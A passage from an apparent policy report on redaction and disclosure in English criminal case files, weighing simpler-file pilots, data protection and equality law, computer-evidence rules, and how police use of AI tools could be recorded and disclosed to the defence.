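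The Policing Productivity Review estimated that not redacting those files would save over 200,000 hours a year, though its lower figure for redaction time would give about 107,000. Better redaction software would also reduce the saving. If software first cut the work by 60%, the larger estimate would fall from 210,000 hours to about 84,000.

The Police Federation, the staff association for officers up to chief inspector, has campaigned since August 2022 for simpler data protection law and better training. The Gloucestershire Police Federation's *National Detective Forum 'Simplify DG6' Campaign results in revised principles for Redaction* (2022) complained that an official review had acknowledged the pressure on officers but recommended nothing that would relieve it immediately. The Federation soon won revised principles for redaction from police chiefs and the CPS, and later some support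 from MPs for a "data bubble", in which police could share unredacted files with prosecutors.

Stephen Parkinson, the Director of Public Prosecutions, largely agrees with the officers. He told the Police Federation's conference that redaction should move to after charge, and that redacting material for cases that nobody prosecutes "simply doesn't make sense" (Police Federation, *#SimplifyDG6 campaign to result in new simplified disclosure guidance*, 2025).

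The minister was less receptive when an MP asked about ending redaction for files sent to the CPS. In her written answer of 28 October 2025, *Crown Prosecution Service*, Jones (2025) called redaction an important way to keep personal information out of the wrong hands. She acknowledged the burden and repeated the estimate of over 200,000 hours, but described technology as "key to reducing this burden" and promised to explore changes to the process. She did not assess the effect on response times or victims, which the MP had asked about.

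By July 2026 the government had firmed up its objection to the data bubble, saying it would need "significant and unprecedented changes" to data protection and human rights law, and to the common law on confidentiality. The Home Office is instead looking for a more efficient process within existing law. The government's objection may well be right, but its response gives no detailed argument for it. Data protection law does not mention redaction by name. It requires personal data to be relevant and not excessive for its purpose, and how much a prosecutor needs to see is open to argument.

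Moving redaction to after charge would have drawbacks too. More people at the CPS would see witnesses' addresses and victims' medical details, including in cases that never lead to a charge. Officers would have less time to redact the remaining files, because the defence needs the prosecution's initial details before the first hearing. Both drawbacks seem manageable, because prosecutors already handle sensitive material and the deadlines would apply only to cases going to court.

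#### Shorter files

A second reform would reduce what goes into the file. Home Office analysis of case files found that much of the redaction work comes from the presumption that the defence will receive items such as incident logs and crime reports. Pilots in Merseyside, Cheshire and the South East are testing a simpler approach.

Tim De Meyer, who leads on disclosure for the NPCC, told the Federation's conference that the pilot was saving about seven hours a case. Officers in Kent reported a 37% time saving across nearly 400 files in five weeks. If those files normally took 21 hours each, as Kent had estimated in an earlier survey, the saving would be 7.8 hours a file, which is broadly consistent with De Meyer's figure. Parkinson said charging decisions in domestic abuse cases were taking nine days in the Merseyside and Cheshire pilots, compared with 28.

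These figures come from people who had campaigned for the change or were running it, and the conference report does not mention a comparison group, so they have the same weaknesses as forces' claims about AI. Even so, a shorter list of tasks is a more believable cause of a large saving than a tool whose output somebody has to check. If the change saved seven hours on each of the 180,000 files a year, the total would be 1.26 million hours, about a fifth of the government's AI forecast. The real total would be lower, because the simpler approach will not suit every case.

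The NPCC has also cut the investigation management document from 11 pages to three and moved it to after charge. If the time fell in proportion to the length, this would save about 390,000 of the 540,000 hours a year that the old form took, without any AI. Officers will probably save less than that, because thinking about an investigation takes longer than filling in pages, although they would also no longer write the document for cases that end before charge.

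Unlike faster software, shorter files create a risk that officers will overlook material they should disclose to the defence. In the pub case, the incident log might record the 999 caller saying that both men were fighting. Under the present rules, the log goes to the prosecutor with the file. If the pilots' shorter list left out the log, the officer would have to recognise that the caller's statement could help the defence. The government cited this risk when it refused, for now, to abolish the presumption altogether. A narrower list seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody checks what material the pilots missed as well as how many hours they saved.

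In May 2026 the CPS already reduced what it needs before charge in some hate crime cases, according to Police Professional's *CPS issues new guidance to speed up hate crime prosecutions* (2026). Because requirements are changing, a force that signs a long redaction contract now could be paying in two years to automate work that officers no longer have to do.

### Data protection and equality law

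Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers the police's use of personal data for law enforcement. Its rules apply whether an officer or software writes the document, but some are particularly relevant to language models. Police must keep personal data accurate, distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and distinguish between suspects, victims and witnesses. A summary that says a witness saw a punch when she only heard it could break the accuracy rule. A model that changed "the officer thought he was drunk" to "he was drunk" would present an opinion as a fact.

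A police force can normally use especially sensitive data, such as health records, only when this is strictly necessary for the purpose. Using a dentist's note about the broken tooth easily passes that test, but uploading the victim's whole medical history for a quick summary might not. The force must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk processing. If a supplier handles the data for the force, the force also needs a contract that controls what the supplier does with it.

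The Act has extra safeguards for significant decisions that involve no meaningful human judgement. These should rarely apply to a case file, because an officer approves it and a prosecutor decides on the charge. It is less clear whether they apply when software ranks a message so low that nobody reads it. Arguably, the software has then made a decision about the evidence by itself, but a court probably would not treat one unread message as a significant decision under the Act.

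Under the Equality Act 2010, police must not discriminate in their work. They must also consider how a policy will affect people with different protected characteristics, such as race or disability. The Court of Appeal applied this second duty to software in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The court found that the force had not done enough to find out whether the product was biased, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse this.

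That reasoning should also apply to transcription. One speech recognition setup in the NatWest researchers' tests made far more errors with Scottish speakers than with anyone else. A force whose software had a similar problem with a local ethnic minority's accent would be in a weak legal position if it had never tested for it. The College of Policing's equality assessment of its general guidance on data-driven technologies would not be enough, because it cannot show how a particular product performs on local voices.

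### The rules on computer evidence

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000, the party relying on a computer record had to show that the machine had worked properly. The presumption became controversial after the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors used faulty accounting data to convict sub-postmasters. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025, but the July 2026 response on disclosure does not deal with it.

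The presumption makes some sense for the time stamp on a phone message, but it suits a language model badly, because a model can work exactly as intended and still produce invented facts. However, much of what these tools write is not itself evidence. A case summary helps a prosecutor find the evidence, and a transcript helps a court follow a recording. If either is wrong, lawyers can go back to the original.

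A court may rely on the exact words of a witness statement. The statement carries weight because the witness signs a declaration that it is true, so it is not inadmissible merely because AI drafted it. But the signature is a reliable check only if the witness reads the draft carefully. A tired victim who signs six pages at midnight may not notice that the AI has added a description of the weather that she never gave. If the defence finds out, it can question her about the addition, and a judge can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

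### Whether the defence must be told

No general rule appears to oblige police or prosecutors to tell the defence that AI was used to help prepare a file, so whether they must do so depends on the ordinary disclosure duties. A prompt or an AI draft can be relevant material. If it is, police should keep and list it, and the prosecution must disclose it if it meets the disclosure test. The officer's prompt in *Gibson*, which asked for the highest sentence, plainly needed disclosing, but a request to correct the spelling in an email probably did not.

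This depends on the officer first recognising that a chat with Copilot might be relevant and then saving it. Kent's requirement to list relevant AI output on the schedule is clearer, but it is one force's policy.

In the Crown Court, the CPS already has to prepare a disclosure management document, which explains how the prosecution has approached disclosure. Fisher wanted it to cover the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality, and to reach the defence at least seven days before the main preparatory hearing. The government agreed in principle to add information, but it has not settled the details and wants to pilot the timing. If the pub assault stayed in the magistrates' court, the suspect would not get this document.

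Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts, proposed a more direct check, in which the defence could suggest search terms for the unused material, subject to the judge's decision, and see the results. In the pub assault, the defence could start with "glass", "Friday" and the name of the victim's friend. The government accepted the principle but has yet to work out how it would apply to AI tools. The right would be valuable because the defence could test the software without understanding how it worked.

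### Defence lawyers' concerns and the replies

Eddison-Cook worries most about unequal resources. To challenge a disclosure decision, a lawyer may need to know what data a model was trained on, what instructions it was given, and whether a person looked at the disputed item. A large firm can hire an expert, but a small legal aid practice usually can't. He also worries that models could reproduce biases in past police records, and that neither side would have the expertise to notice.

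Police leaders have replied mostly with assurances about testing and human control. Alex Murray of PoliceAI called disclosure "an essential safeguard" and promised forces access to rigorously tested tools. Parkinson told the Federation that people would always make the final decisions. These commitments are reasonable but do not fully answer the objection. A person making the final decision can consider only what the software has found, so human control does little to improve recall, the share of relevant material that a review finds.

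The defence also cannot count on prosecutors to catch every mistake. In November 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that the CPS had again cited a legal authority that does not exist. The court called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it did not affect the outcome. Whatever caused the error, checking whether a case exists is far easier than checking whether a summary of 4,000 messages has left something out.

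The sharpest disagreement is over certification. Fisher wanted the relevant officer in each Crown Court case to certify that staff had configured the software correctly and used it competently. Operational agencies objected to making individuals responsible for this, and the government agreed with them. The objection has some merit, because a detective constable cannot vouch for how a language model works internally. But an assurance that the organisation tests its software would not show the defence which date range an officer chose, and the wrong range could exclude every threat on the pub victim's phone.

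An automatic record could meet both concerns. For each search, the software could save the model's version, the instructions, the date range, how many items were searched and how many a person opened. The officer would not have to certify anything she did not understand, and the defence would have something specific to challenge. This would fit the government's plans, since it has already said the protocol should cover record-keeping and make the use of AI auditable.

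Eddison-Cook also discusses independent scrutiny, either by a statutory regulator like the one for forensic science or by a single expert whom both sides accept. He acknowledges that a regulator could be slow and that experts would be expensive. For ordinary files, a regulator looks better because it could test a product once, so each assault case would not need its own expert. Experts could then concentrate on the largest frauds.

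A less noticed recommendation could also help. When the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction because of a disclosure failure, Fisher wants the prosecuting authority to find out why and consider whether other cases have the same problem, and the government agreed. This will matter more as forces adopt shared software, because a fault in a national tool could affect thousands of cases rather than the few affected by one officer's careless search.

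### Which guidance binds

Police have a growing pile of guidance on AI, and its legal force varies widely.

| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice under the 1996 Act | Recording, keeping and listing material | Statutory: courts must take a relevant breach into account |
| Attorney General's guidelines | How to apply the disclosure rules | Not statutory, but police and prosecutors should follow them |
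| Director's Guidance on Charging | What police send to prosecutors, and who charges | The Director issues it under statute, and decisions that go against it may face legal challenge |
| College's professional practice on data-driven technologies | How forces should adopt such tools | Officers should take it into account, but may depart from it for a good reason |
| College's guidance on building AI tools | Choosing, testing and introducing AI | Adds no new obligations |
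| NPCC covenant on AI | Principles for responsible use | A public commitment by police chiefs |
| NPCC playbook and the checklist it produced with PROBabLE Futures | Practical advice for projects | Advisory |

Murray said in the NPCC's *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024) that "we have all signed up" to the covenant, and that police use of AI would always be responsible, transparent and explainable. Explainability is hard to promise because the software's developers often cannot say why it left out a particular message. A defence lawyer could cite the covenant in court, but breaching it would not by itself be unlawful.

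Individual officers may face stricter rules than their force does. An officer who ignores her force's policy on Copilot can face misconduct proceedings even if she has broken no law. A chief constable who ignores the NPCC's playbook risks much less, unless the same conduct also breaks data protection, equality or disclosure law.

The new protocol's effect therefore depends largely on where the government puts it. If the revised code of practice refers to the protocol and requires forces to keep records of their AI searches, judges will have to consider a relevant failure to do so. If the protocol stands alone, like the covenant, a force short of time could neglect it, and the suspect in the pub case could do little about it.
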